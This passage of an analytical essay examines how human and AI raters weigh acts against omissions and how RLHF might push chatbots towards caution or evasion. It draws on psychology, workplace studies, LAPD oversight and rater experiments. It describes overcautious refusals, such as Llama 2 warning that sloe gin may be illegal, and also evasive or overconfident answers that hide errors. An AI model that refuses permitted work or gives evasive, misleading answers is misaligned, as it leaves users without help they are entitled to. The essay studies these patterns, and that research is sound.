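Part of the measured effect, though, probably reflects reasonable inferences. Jamison and colleagues' participants saw only one ending and read more ill intent into the acts, so their d of 0.45 mixes any bias with a judgement of John's character. Spranca and colleagues had put the endings side by side to prevent this. Similarly, a person rating AI answers might take a false claim about cold remedies as evidence that the system will make other false claims, which could justify a heavier penalty than this one answer deserves.

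Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, point out that blaming acts can also be efficient. When one person drops litter on a beach, dozens of others could pick it up, so it takes less effort to punish the person who dropped it. They tested this in a game for real money. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Two others could press green buttons to restore the victim's money, at a cost of 40 units between them. If nobody did, a bystander could propose fines for the player who had pressed red and for those who had refused to press green. Another version had two red buttons and one green, so the efficient policy was to punish the single omission.

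Players still fined acts more than omissions on average, and the change in efficiency made only a modest difference. But they fined omissions too, and many said that punishing omissions was as fair as punishing acts. These players were also more likely to fine both. This suggests that at least some people treat acts and omissions differently because of their views about fairness, not because of a mistake in reasoning, although people may also adjust their stated views to fit what they have just done.

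Expectations also affect these judgments. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, argue that people react more strongly to departures from what seems normal, and that doing nothing usually seems normal. When an earlier loss has made people expect a change of course, inaction can bring more regret than action. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people showed the opposite of omission bias when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility. A chatbot asked for help is plausibly in such a position. People expect it to answer, so on this account they would blame it more for openly refusing than they would blame a stranger for staying silent. But an answer that leaves out the cold remedies without saying so still looks normal.

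One common excuse for an omission, that the harm would have happened anyway, seems mistaken for AI answers. In another of Spranca and colleagues' experiments, 14 of 27 people thought a harm less bad when it would have happened even if the person involved had not been there. By that reasoning, leaving out the fact about cold remedies is forgivable, because a user without a chatbot might have taken the hot lemon sachets anyway. But the rater is choosing between two answers, so the omission made a difference if the other answer would have prevented the overdose.

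### When bad features outweigh good ones

A rater could also penalize errors heavily without caring whether they are acts or omissions. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, argue that people and animals generally give more weight to bad things than to good ones. For example, a cockroach ruins a meal by touching it, but even the most delicious food can't make a plate of cockroaches fit to eat by touching them.

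They distinguish two effects. Losing $100 may feel worse than winning $100 feels good, which they call negative potency. In negativity dominance, a combination of good and bad events feels worse than the sum of its parts. For example, suppose a person has to win $150 to feel as good as losing $100 feels bad. Winning $150 and losing $100 should together leave that person feeling neutral, but under negativity dominance the combination still feels bad. One insulting sentence in an otherwise excellent answer could have this effect on a rater.

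Negativity bias doesn't automatically favour caution, because an open refusal should suffer from it at least as much as an insult does.

Rozin and Royzman themselves note that evidence of *positive* biases could fill a book, and that it is hard to show that a good thing and a bad thing are equally strong unless both come in a unit such as money. Hair and Bond (2017) later found a narrower effect in *Attribute Dismissal and Valence Effects in Preferential Decision Processing*. They had people choose between two restaurants after reading good and bad news about important features, such as food safety, and minor ones, such as décor and free wi-fi. Across four such experiments, people thought more about bad news than good news only for the features they considered most important. For the rest, the difference shrank or reversed, apparently because people dismissed faults they didn't care about.

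So which errors raters punish too heavily may depend on what they have come to see as important, and instructions can change that. The ChatGPT reviewers who check for flattery and excess emojis might give tone more weight than they would have on their own.

### Failing to notice what is missing

Both biases above apply only to faults the rater has noticed. Overlooking an omission is a separate failing, which lowers d in the simple model instead of raising k.

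Pigeons learn faster when food comes from pecking at pictures that contain a certain feature than when it comes from pecking at pictures without that feature. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons, attributes it to how animals learn from errors. A feature that signals food appears on every rewarded trial, so the bird quickly learns to respond to it. If the feature's absence signals food instead, the bird first has to learn to respond to each background separately. This explanation concerns learning over many trials, so it only loosely supports claims about someone reading a single answer.

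Research on shoppers is closer to the rater's task. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 171 students read four comments about a touring bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the comments away and asked which features matter most when judging bicycles in general. The students could list between four and eight features.

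On average, the students named 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other group had seen. Each set was the missing one in half of the design, so the gap can't come from one set being more important. The students seem to have based their idea of what a good bicycle needs on what they had read, and tended to leave out features that nobody had mentioned to them. Favourable and unfavourable comments had the same effect overall, which is another reason to distinguish this effect from negativity bias. Some students may have listed whatever was fresh in their minds, but a rater who has just read an answer could do the same.

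Consumer researchers call this omission neglect, and it can make people overconfident. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe an earlier study of cameras in which people with little or moderate knowledge were as favourable and as confident about a camera after reading a few good points as after reading many. They became more moderate only when something made them aware that important information was missing. A rater could easily give full marks to a fluent, correct but incomplete answer about paracetamol for the same reason.

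Several things helped people notice missing information. Students who knew a lot about bicycles named the features they had read about and the missing ones almost equally often (2.22 against 1.78), though there were only 18 such students. In a second experiment, students read about a car with a good price and three other selling points, and half of them also read about a rival car with six different ones. Reading about the rival made their opinion of the first car less extreme and reduced the weight they gave to its advertised features. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were also more sensitive to missing information, and more moderate in their judgements, when they were thinking concretely rather than abstractly.

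Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that having people think about their criteria before they saw the product also helped, even without a rival product for comparison. The summaries that OpenAI's contractors write before scoring may help in a similar way, but a contractor who doesn't know that cold remedies contain paracetamol would still not think to look for the warning.

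## Evidence from performance appraisal and the oversight of workers

Managers also score work on incomplete information, and their scores affect what their staff do next. Workplace research therefore covers how graders weigh faults and how the people they grade adapt, which are the two halves of the process that might make AI cautious.

### How much a bad result counts

Petersen, Kaplan and Samuels (2017), in *Further Evidence on the Negativity Bias in Performance Evaluation*, had people evaluate two managers at a firm that used several performance measures. One manager beat the target on every measure. The other missed it on half of them but beat it by enough on the rest to make the totals equal. (For instance, four results of +5 add up to the same as two of +20 and two of −10.) Participants still favoured the manager with no misses, whether they were playing the supervisor, the consistently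 good manager or the mixed one.

This isn't clearly a mistake. If a firm sets its targets as minimum standards, a miss matters more than an equally large success. The experiment also doesn't separate acts from omissions, since a sales manager can miss a target by running a bad campaign or by running none.

Professional training may lead people to give more weight to bad signs. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, found that experts judging how ill mental patients were gave more weight to the most pathological information than novices did, and attributed this to how the profession socialises its members. Doctors are better than lay raters at finding a dangerous detail in an AI answer, and they may also penalize it more heavily once they find it.

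Ratings also depend on what the rater has just seen. In *Context effects in performance appraisals* (Bravo and Kravitz, 1996), 207 students read about two instructors and then rated a third, average one. They rated the average instructor higher after reading about bad instructors and lower after good ones, and the bad ones had the larger effect. A rater who has just read a terrible AI answer could likewise score a mediocre one too highly.

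None of these experiments compares the penalty for a failed action with the penalty for an equally damaging missed opportunity. Rotundo and Sackett (2002), in *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance*, come closer. They gave managers in five jobs profiles of invented employees, which varied in how well the employees did their core tasks, how much they helped beyond those tasks, and how much harm they did. From the managers' overall ratings, Rotundo and Sackett estimated the weight each manager gave to each component, and found that the weights varied between managers. But failing to offer extra help isn't quite a missed opportunity, and the profiles described it outright, whereas a manager in a real office would first have to notice it.

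### Why missed opportunities leave less evidence

A carmaker sees the losses when it launches a bad model, but it usually gets no sign of its mistake when it rejects a model that would have sold well. *Learning from Omission Errors*, a draft submitted to the journal Organization Science, describes some exceptions. The publishers who turned down J. K. Rowling learned of their mistake because a rival published her, and a mayor who decides against an evacuation learns of the mistake when the hurricane hits. More often, nobody keeps a record of the rejected project or knows how it would have turned out.

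The draft tests this with an online game. Over 20 rounds, participants decided whether to launch a car with a certain engine, transmission and body style. Each feature added or subtracted a fixed amount of profit, so participants could learn which features were good. One group saw results only for the cars they launched. In that group, each wrong launch in the previous four rounds raised the odds of a correct decision by 43%, while wrong rejections had no such effect. Another group also saw what the rejected cars would have earned. In that group, each wrong rejection raised the odds by 39%, while wrong launches did not help.

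The researchers suspected that people had too much to take in, so they reran the game with only two features per car. This time participants learned from wrong launches but showed no clear sign of learning from wrong rejections, even when the screen displayed the profits they had missed. Telling people about an omission may therefore not be enough to make them learn from it.

The percentages are uncertain. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) questioned the statistics in much of this field, and the draft counts only errors from the last four rounds to avoid the distortion that paper described. A second distortion remains because the analysis compares each person with their own average. Suppose someone makes eight mistakes in 20 rounds, entirely at random. If one falls in a given stretch of four rounds, seven are left for the other 16, and the odds of a correct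 decision in the next round are 9 to 7. If two fall in that stretch, the odds are 10 to 6. The extra mistake raises the odds by about 30% without any learning. This would affect both kinds of error, so it doesn't easily explain why the first group learned from one and not the other, but only 123 people took part.

AI developers are in a similar position to the carmaker, since users who get a vague answer and give up rarely tell them.

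### How complaints steer an official

Many organisations look into a case only when somebody complains. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) worked out what happens when only some mistakes produce complaints.

In his model, an official decides whether to give an applicant a benefit, such as a residence permit. Half of the applicants deserve it. The official studies the case and reaches the right view with probability q, which is more than one half. Applicants know whether they deserve the benefit but want it either way.

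Applicants therefore complain when the official wrongly refuses them but not when the official wrongly approves them. As Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) points out, a guilty suspect has no reason to report that the police failed to make an arrest. Prendergast assumes that applicants the official rightly refuses don't complain either, because complaining takes a little effort and an investigation always uncovers the truth.

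The official's superior investigates a share x of the complaints and spot-checks a share y of the approvals. If the superior finds a mistake, the official is penalized.

Now suppose the official believes that an applicant doesn't deserve the permit. An honest refusal will be wrong with probability 1 − q, in which case the applicant complains, so the chance of a penalty is (1 − q)x. Approving the application anyway will be wrong with probability q, but only a spot check can reveal it, so the chance of a penalty is qy. The official has a reason to refuse honestly only if

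(1 − q)x ≤ qy

If an official is right 80% of the time, and a superior investigates every complaint but only 5% of approvals, an honest refusal carries a 20% risk of a penalty. Approving the same request against the official's own judgment carries a 4% risk (5% of 80%). A larger penalty doesn't make honest refusal more attractive, because it increases the expected penalty for both choices by the same proportion.

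To make honesty the safer choice, the superior would have to check at least 25% of approvals. But if the official is honest, only 20% of approvals are wrong, and under the simplest assumption about the cost of checking, 20% is also the most efficient share to check. At that rate, giving in carries only a 16% risk. Prendergast's solution is for the superior to ignore some valid complaints and check more cases in which nobody has complained. In this example, the best policy is to investigate about 95% of complaints and 24% of approvals. This keeps the official honest, but the superior does more checking overall and corrects slightly fewer mistakes.

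The distortion is worse when officials are less sure of their judgement. If they are right only slightly more than half the time, the superior should ignore almost a third of valid complaints, because officials who are often wrong have more to fear from refusing anyone.

Officials in this model lean towards whatever the people who can complain want, rather than towards caution as such. An immigration official approves too many applicants, and a tax inspector goes easy on taxpayers. For a police officer, the people most likely to complain are suspects, who want to be left alone.

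### The Los Angeles police

Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, studied what officers in the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) did when oversight rose in 1998 and fell in late 2002. The increase followed a scandal in an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area. One officer had robbed a bank, another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room, and the courts later overturned more than 100 convictions.

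In 1998 the department began sending every complaint against an officer to its Internal Affairs Division. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000, and the department upheld about half. It dismissed 60 officers in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997. Even a baseless complaint kept an officer from getting a promotion or transfer while the case was open, and investigations took almost nine months on average in 1999. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

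The LAPD couldn't keep up with its caseload of complaints. In November 2002 the monitor of its reform agreement with the US Department of Justice warned that the backlog threatened the agreement. Five days later, the department announced internally that commanding officers could classify complaints as "non-disciplinary", which ruled out any punishment. The public didn't hear about the change. The number of complaints the department upheld fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006.

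Officers used "drive and wave" to mean cruising down a street without getting involved. Prendergast measured this by the ratio of arrests to crimes. The ratio fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and returned to its 1998 level by 2006. For serious crimes, including murder, robbery and burglary, it fell by 29% and later recovered about half of that loss. Arrests for narcotics and prostitution fell by almost 50% and then rebounded. Victims seldom report these offences, so an arrest often depends on an officer noticing something and deciding to act.

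Arrest rates can change for many reasons, so Prendergast compared the LAPD with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby communities with a similar population. Oversight of the Sheriff's Department didn't change, and its arrest-to-crime ratio varied by no more than 4% after 1998. The ratio also hardly moved at the nine sheriff's stations surrounded by LAPD territory. Arrests by the FBI and the California Highway Patrol inside LAPD territory didn't follow the LAPD's pattern. LAPD arrests also fell relative to the number of telephone calls to the police and units sent out, so officers hadn't simply stopped recording crimes.

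The drop affected 17 of the LAPD's 18 stations, but its size depends on the method. Prendergast also compared arrest rates for serious crimes station by station, leaving out aggravated assault because its definition had changed. Relative to the sheriff's stations, the LAPD's rate fell by about 26% when he gave each station and type of crime equal weight, and by 12% when he gave common crimes more weight.

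The scandal could have reduced arrests by making the public less willing to help the police. Prendergast replies that it broke in 1997 and 1998, while the large fall in arrests came only in 2000, once officers had had time to see how complaints ended. He also finds that a similar ratio fell by 18% after the Rodney King case, in which the acquittal of four LAPD officers set off six days of unrest. That is less than half the fall after 1998, but it is large enough that the scandal may explain part of the first drop.

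The change in 2002 is cleaner evidence, because it came from an administrative backlog that the public knew little about. The agreement with the Justice Department can't explain the recovery, since it put more limits on officers. A more serious rival explanation is that the LAPD got a new chief in October 2002, William Bratton, who was known for energetic policing in New York. Prendergast doesn't address his arrival when discussing alternative explanations. It could account for some of the recovery, though not for the earlier fall.

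Prendergast thinks officers withdrew because suspects could complain about what an officer did, but victims could rarely prove that an officer had failed to act. Even serious crimes led to an arrest only about 20% of the time, so a victim couldn't tell whether an officer had been idle or unlucky. Only nine of the 71 neglect-of-duty complaints that the department upheld in the first quarter of 2005 concerned a failure to investigate properly. If victims had kept officers at work, arrests for crimes with victims should have fallen much less than narcotics arrests, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

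The effect on crime is uncertain. Between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose by 49% in LAPD territory and by 17% in a group of neighbouring cities, but didn't rise in the sheriff's territory. Homicides in LAPD territory then fell by about a third by 2006. Prendergast concludes that the withdrawal probably affected homicides, but cautions that before 1998 they had been falling faster in LAPD territory than in the sheriff's. He takes no position on total crime, because the LAPD's record between 1998 and 2002 doesn't stand out from the rest of California's.

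Fewer arrests aren't always a loss, since some of the arrests not made might have been unjustified or involved illegal force. Oversight probably restrained officers in ways people wanted. After it weakened, use of force per serious crime rose by 35%, and street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006. From 2007 to 2009, the department upheld none of 800 complaints of racial profiling.

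In Prendergast's model, stronger oversight by suspects makes officers use less force, provided that victims can also hold them to account. Without accountability to victims, officers stop engaging altogether, including some who would have behaved properly, because any encounter can get out of hand and lead to a complaint. Prendergast doesn't argue against police reform, and he suggests randomly checking unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up.

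### Lenient supervisors

Ordinary supervisors tend to err in the other direction, by rating their staff too generously. *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) reviews decades of evidence for this. Bretz and colleagues found in 1992 that organisations with five-level scales typically put two-thirds of their employees in the top two levels. Even in professional football, where performance is easy to watch, *Optimistic and Positivity Biases in Employee Ratings* (2015) found that raters looking back or ahead rated 164 players at a German club's youth academy above their actual performance during the season.

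*Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) offers one explanation for inflated ratings. A manager who tries to be accurate but feels worse about marking someone too low than too high will give the higher mark when in doubt. Someone rating a chatbot has less reason to feel this way, since no colleague will lose a bonus or complain about the score.

Leniency may also be good management. Marchegiani and colleagues tested this with 84 people in Rome, who counted how often the digit 1 appeared in tables of 50 digits. After a ten-minute trial, each person was offered a €6.60 bonus for reaching a target in a 40-minute session, set at 90% of their trial speed. Before the session, they said whether they would do the task or skip it under each of three contracts, and a random draw decided which contract applied. A computer acted as supervisor, and participants knew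 how often it would make mistakes. Some participants also got base pay of €5.28 whatever they did, and the rest got none.

| Contract | Chance of the bonus after reaching the target | Chance of the bonus after skipping the task | Did the task, no base pay | Did the task, €5.28 base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 100% | 0% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Severe | 20% | 0% | 32.5% | 54.5% |
| Lenient | 100% | 80% | 62.5% | 70.5% |

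Under both the severe and the lenient contract, doing the work raised the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, worth €1.32 on average. Standard economic theory predicts that the two would motivate people equally, but far more people worked under the lenient one. Marchegiani and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. People who work under the severe contract will probably miss the bonus and be disappointed, whereas working under the lenient one guarantees it. The researchers accept that fear of regret or a sense of unfairness could also explain the result.

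Leniency is compatible with the experiments on bad results, because a manager can give almost everyone a four or a five and still subtract more for a missed target than they add for an equally large success. When a rater compares two answers, being equally lenient towards both doesn't change which one they prefer. Leniency would affect the comparison if it made raters excuse errors, which would lower k in the simple model and favour direct answers.

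### How far the comparison with AI holds

An officer who drives past a crime does so to avoid a complaint. A chatbot can end up behaving similarly without fearing complaints. If raters mark down a wrong dose but overlook a missing warning, training will favour answers that say less about doses.

The results from Rome probably don't carry over to RLHF. Training responds to the gap in average reward between two kinds of behaviour, and that gap is one-fifth of the bonus under both the severe and the lenient contract. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, the two contracts would therefore produce the same behaviour, so a developer doesn't need to be lenient for training to work.

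Police officers also had reasons to keep working that had nothing to do with complaints. They had to answer radio calls, and many presumably wanted to catch criminals. In RLHF, the nearest equivalent is the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. If that penalty is weak, the model could drift further than the officers did.

The comparison is weakest on how mistakes are found. An officer who drove past left no file for anyone to review, while a rater sees a chatbot's evasive answer alongside another answer. Preference comparisons don't depend on a complaint, so they are closer to the random checks that Prendergast recommends. His model fits better where somebody has to object first, as with thumbs-down clicks, news stories and incident reports. In those cases, a lack of complaints is hard to interpret. Prendergast contrasts the police with Amazon, whose customers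 complain if a parcel doesn't arrive, so no complaint means it came. A user who doesn't complain about an answer on paracetamol may have learned everything they needed, or may still not know that cold remedies contain it.

His model also implies that complaints needn't make AI cautious. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, argues that customers' feedback improves decisions when customers want what the organisation wants, and can make decisions worse when they don't. Most people who ask a chatbot about paracetamol want a correct and complete answer, as the developer does. Someone who wants to poison a housemate will object to a refusal but not to a full answer, and the housemate never sees the conversation. User feedback should therefore push a chatbot towards answering, including in some cases where the answer harms other people. Reviewers told to look for harmful content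 should push it towards caution.

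## Experiments on what raters notice in AI answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested raters on actual chatbot answers rather than on stand-ins such as tennis players, bicycles and police officers. The chatbots they used are long out of date, but raters may still have the same habits.

### Which errors lower the overall score

The researchers collected 900 texts, most of them written by four chatbots and the rest by people. Each text summarised a news article, advertised a product or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers marked each of ten kinds of error as present or absent in every text. A separate group, who never saw the list of errors, imagined that they had sent the request themselves and gave each text an overall score from one to five by whatever criteria they thought important. Both groups saw two texts at a time.

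Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Open refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies, such as a summary that changed what the article had reported, lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest. Harmful content, such as insults, appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, too few to determine how raters react to it.

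A small penalty for false statements could mean that raters didn't notice them, or that they noticed and didn't much mind. It could also be partly a statistical artefact, because noise in the error marks shrinks the estimated penalty. Workers who marked the same texts agreed less closely about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Refusal was the only real omission on the list, so a paracetamol answer that never mentions cold remedies would have passed all ten checks.

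An obvious fault in an answer also affected how workers judged its other qualities. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a different request. Workers gave that answer the lower score more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and then find errors to match.

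### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, the chatbots received hidden instructions about style. One told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. The researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves, to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers were missing. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

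| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They marked errors in those answers less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with more than half as often in the cautious answers. The researchers' figures are rough, because they cover only about 50 or 60 answers per style and come from people who were testing their own hypothesis. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer facts to get wrong. But the crowdworkers marked errors less often as the answers became more assertive, and nothing in the researchers' checks suggests that the assertive answers were more accurate.

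The instructions asked workers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but few can have had time to do much of this. Workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent under three minutes reading two answers and checking both for at least seven kinds of error.

For answers written without a style instruction, the crowdworkers caught roughly a fifth of factual errors. With the simple model's invented values, raters who catch a fifth of wrong answers and give the rest full marks would push a system towards overconfidence, even if they also missed half of what a cautious answer lacks.

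Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that training does this. Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Cohere had also used preference scores to tune Command. An assertive tone is also not the same as a willingness to help. When asked how to make sloe gin, Llama 2 in its ordinary style warned that this might be illegal and suggested buying something else.

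Crowdworkers sometimes reject accurate statements. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowdworkers looked for errors in short highlights drawn from longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks, and experts who examined a sample of the passages that workers had marked as wrong found no error in slightly over half. The suspected cause is that workers marked statements as false when they couldn't quickly find them in the long source text. Haste can therefore lead raters to reject true claims when the evidence is hard to find in a long document, as well as to accept false ones when they have nothing to check them against.

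### Omissions in medical advice

Medicine has the most detailed figures on how much harm omissions do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They added 1,000 variants with changed details that shouldn't affect the advice.

To identify what AI answers left out, Wu and colleagues first had to establish what belonged in them. They had eight language models propose good and bad steps a doctor might take in each case, and merged the proposals into 4,249 options. Three physicians independently rated each option on a nine-point scale, giving 12,747 ratings. A score of 7 or more meant that a doctor should take the step, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A score of 3 or less meant that recommending the step was an error of commission. The researchers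 called an error severe only if all three physicians did.

They then tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

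The 80% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. An AI grader compared the answers with the physicians' list, and it often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. The calculation also assumes the doctor treats the advice as complete. Still, a rater who catches every false statement in these answers but none of the omissions would miss most of the severe errors.

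Wu and colleagues also had 101 practising physicians write plans for the same cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. Physicians did better with the AI but often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's. These physicians were writing plans, not rating answers, and may have thought some steps too obvious to mention. But doctors who can read a valuable recommendation and not use it may also fail to give credit for it when comparing two answers.

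### Raters with and without a list

Researchers could test whether raters overlook omissions by giving two groups the same incomplete answers, and only one group a checklist or reference answer. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Ten scientists asked an AI system questions about their own papers. Each scientist judged the answers unaided, then again with a list of common errors.

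| Error | Noticed unaided | Noticed with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the main point | 8 of 10 | 1 |
| Lacked details | 8 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole relevant section | 4 | 1 |
| Left out references | 2 | 3 |
| Made up citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists had little trouble spotting the larger omissions, because each knew what the paper contained. They did badly on invented journal names, page numbers and similar details. Only one caught such an error unaided, and it was a mistake in their own name. (The paper's text names only five scientists, not eight, who caught one with the list.) There was no control group, so the scientists might have found some of these errors on a second reading without the list.

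An outsider would have found the omissions much harder to notice. In an earlier round, the system correctly named four measurements that engineers had made on a set of microphones, but left out details such as the calibration settings and the test environment. The experts working on the project thought these omissions made the answer misleading, but a reader who didn't know the paper would see four correct items and no sign that anything was missing. One of the ten scientists worried that users wouldn't know when the system had ignored an important section.

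Some answers avoided the question. A scientist who asked how engineers make diffractive optics, components that bend light with fine patterns, got a description of what the optics do. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, but it didn't answer the question. Only one scientist reported this unaided, and two more did so with the list. Such answers may have been rare, but an evasive answer made of true statements is probably easier to miss than a refusal.

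Doctors who have the source in front of them also notice gaps. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' records. When the physicians complained about inaccuracy, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information, but gaps may simply have been more common. A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues used a better test, planting known errors in clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians in that study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is evidence against the idea that people are always worse at noticing omissions.

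AI judges, however, are much worse at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes of medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or changing a fact. They gave AI judges the transcript and measured how often the judges scored the flawed copy below the original. Depending on the judge's design, the rate was 79 to 94% for added or changed facts, but only 50 to 63% for missing ones, where guessing would achieve 50%. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no sentence in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript.

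Rewording the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. Making the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but even the method that caught the most omissions flagged only 37% of the notes that had them, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when AI reviewers checked answer keys. The reviewers caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries that the researchers had added, but only 10 to 15% of the correct entries that the researchers had deleted. A developer who replaces expert raters with AI judges may therefore get ratings that penalize omissions less.

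A list of errors can also change what raters care about. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, some workers checked for specific errors before giving an overall score. Their overall scores followed nearly every kind of error on the list more closely than did the scores of workers who hadn't seen it. A list with no entry for missing information could therefore draw raters' attention further away from omissions.

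### When the benefit comes after the rating

A rater can also miss a benefit of an answer because it hasn't appeared yet. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, gives an example. In it, 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on introducing hybrid work.

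For the first brief, about half of the participants used an ordinary chat window and could ask for a draft straight away. The others first had to say what their message was, who would read it and what the reader should do. The assistant then suggested ways to structure and analyse the task, and they chose among them before it wrote anything. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary chat window.

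The people who had to plan wrote modestly better first briefs (g = 0.29). A random brief from their group would beat a random one from the other group about 58% of the time. They also wrote slightly better second briefs (g = 0.21), this time without the planning questions, and gave the assistant clearer instructions. An AI judge produced these scores, and human raters who read 107 of the briefs favoured the same group by a wider margin. In a survey three days later, 65% of the planners could name the topic of their first brief, against 46% of the others. Only about half of the participants responded, so the size of the memory effect is very uncertain.

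Yet the planners rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported more mental strain.

They gave this rating straight after the first brief. By then they had put in all the extra time and effort, working for an average of 28 minutes against 16 for the other group, but they couldn't yet see most of the benefit. None of them had seen the brief they would have written without the questions, so they couldn't tell that theirs was better. They also hadn't written the second brief yet, and couldn't know what they would remember three days later. Kewenig and colleagues compare this with active learning in the classroom, where students learn more but give the lessons lower ratings.

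The low ratings may have been partly fair. Many people wouldn't spend an extra 11 minutes on a slightly better brief, and some participants said that specifying everything up front was a burden. Raters who saw both briefs side by side might also have noticed the better one and preferred it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about ratings like a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, but weaker evidence about comparisons of finished work.

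A system trained on such ratings would learn to produce a draft immediately instead of asking questions first. This pressure differs from the one towards caution but can cause the same omissions. Someone who asks about paracetamol might be better served by being asked what else they are taking. The question would annoy them for a few seconds, and their rating can reflect that, but they may never know if it prevents an overdose.

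### Longer answers

So far, these experiments suggest that an answer can leave a lot out without losing marks. But raters also like longer answers, which counts against leaving things out. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Very short answers, including most refusals, would do badly with such raters.

It is harder to tell whether raters reward the extra information or only the appearance of it. Hosking and colleagues compared answers that happened to differ in length, so the longer ones may have deserved their higher scores. They also cite a 2023 study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people chose a human's answer over ChatGPT's more often than not, but still preferred ChatGPT's 39% of the time even though 52% of its answers contained errors. Hosking and colleagues report that Kabir and colleagues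 attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

Longer answers can be more complete. When Wu and colleagues added instructions that encouraged complete recommendations, the general chatbots gave better medical advice. The same instructions made the clinical tools' advice worse, probably because their developers had already tuned them to cover what mattered.

Layout can also make a text look more complete. The planners' briefs in the Microsoft experiment had more headings, and human raters who saw the formatting judged the first briefs to be better organised. An AI judge's scores for the same briefs without formatting showed no clear difference in organisation. This doesn't prove that the headings misled anyone, because the AI judge's scores showed smaller differences on almost everything, and headings do help a reader. But a higher mark for organisation is weak evidence of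 better content.

Experts seem harder to impress. Of the ten scientists who judged answers about their own papers, eight complained without prompting that the answers were wordy, eight complained of irrelevant material, and eight complained of missing details. At least six must therefore have complained of both wordiness and missing details, though not necessarily about the same answers.

Length is only sometimes a good clue for a rater who doesn't know the subject. If one paracetamol answer is longer because it mentions cold remedies, a rater who prefers longer answers will choose the right one. But if the extra length comes from three paragraphs on rest, fluids and when to see a doctor, the same rater may choose it over a short answer that has the warning. None of these experiments kept length constant while removing an important fact, so they can't show which happens more often. I expect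 a preference for length to help raters mark down refusals but not partial compliance, because general safety advice can make an incomplete answer as long as a complete one.

### What knowledge and time change

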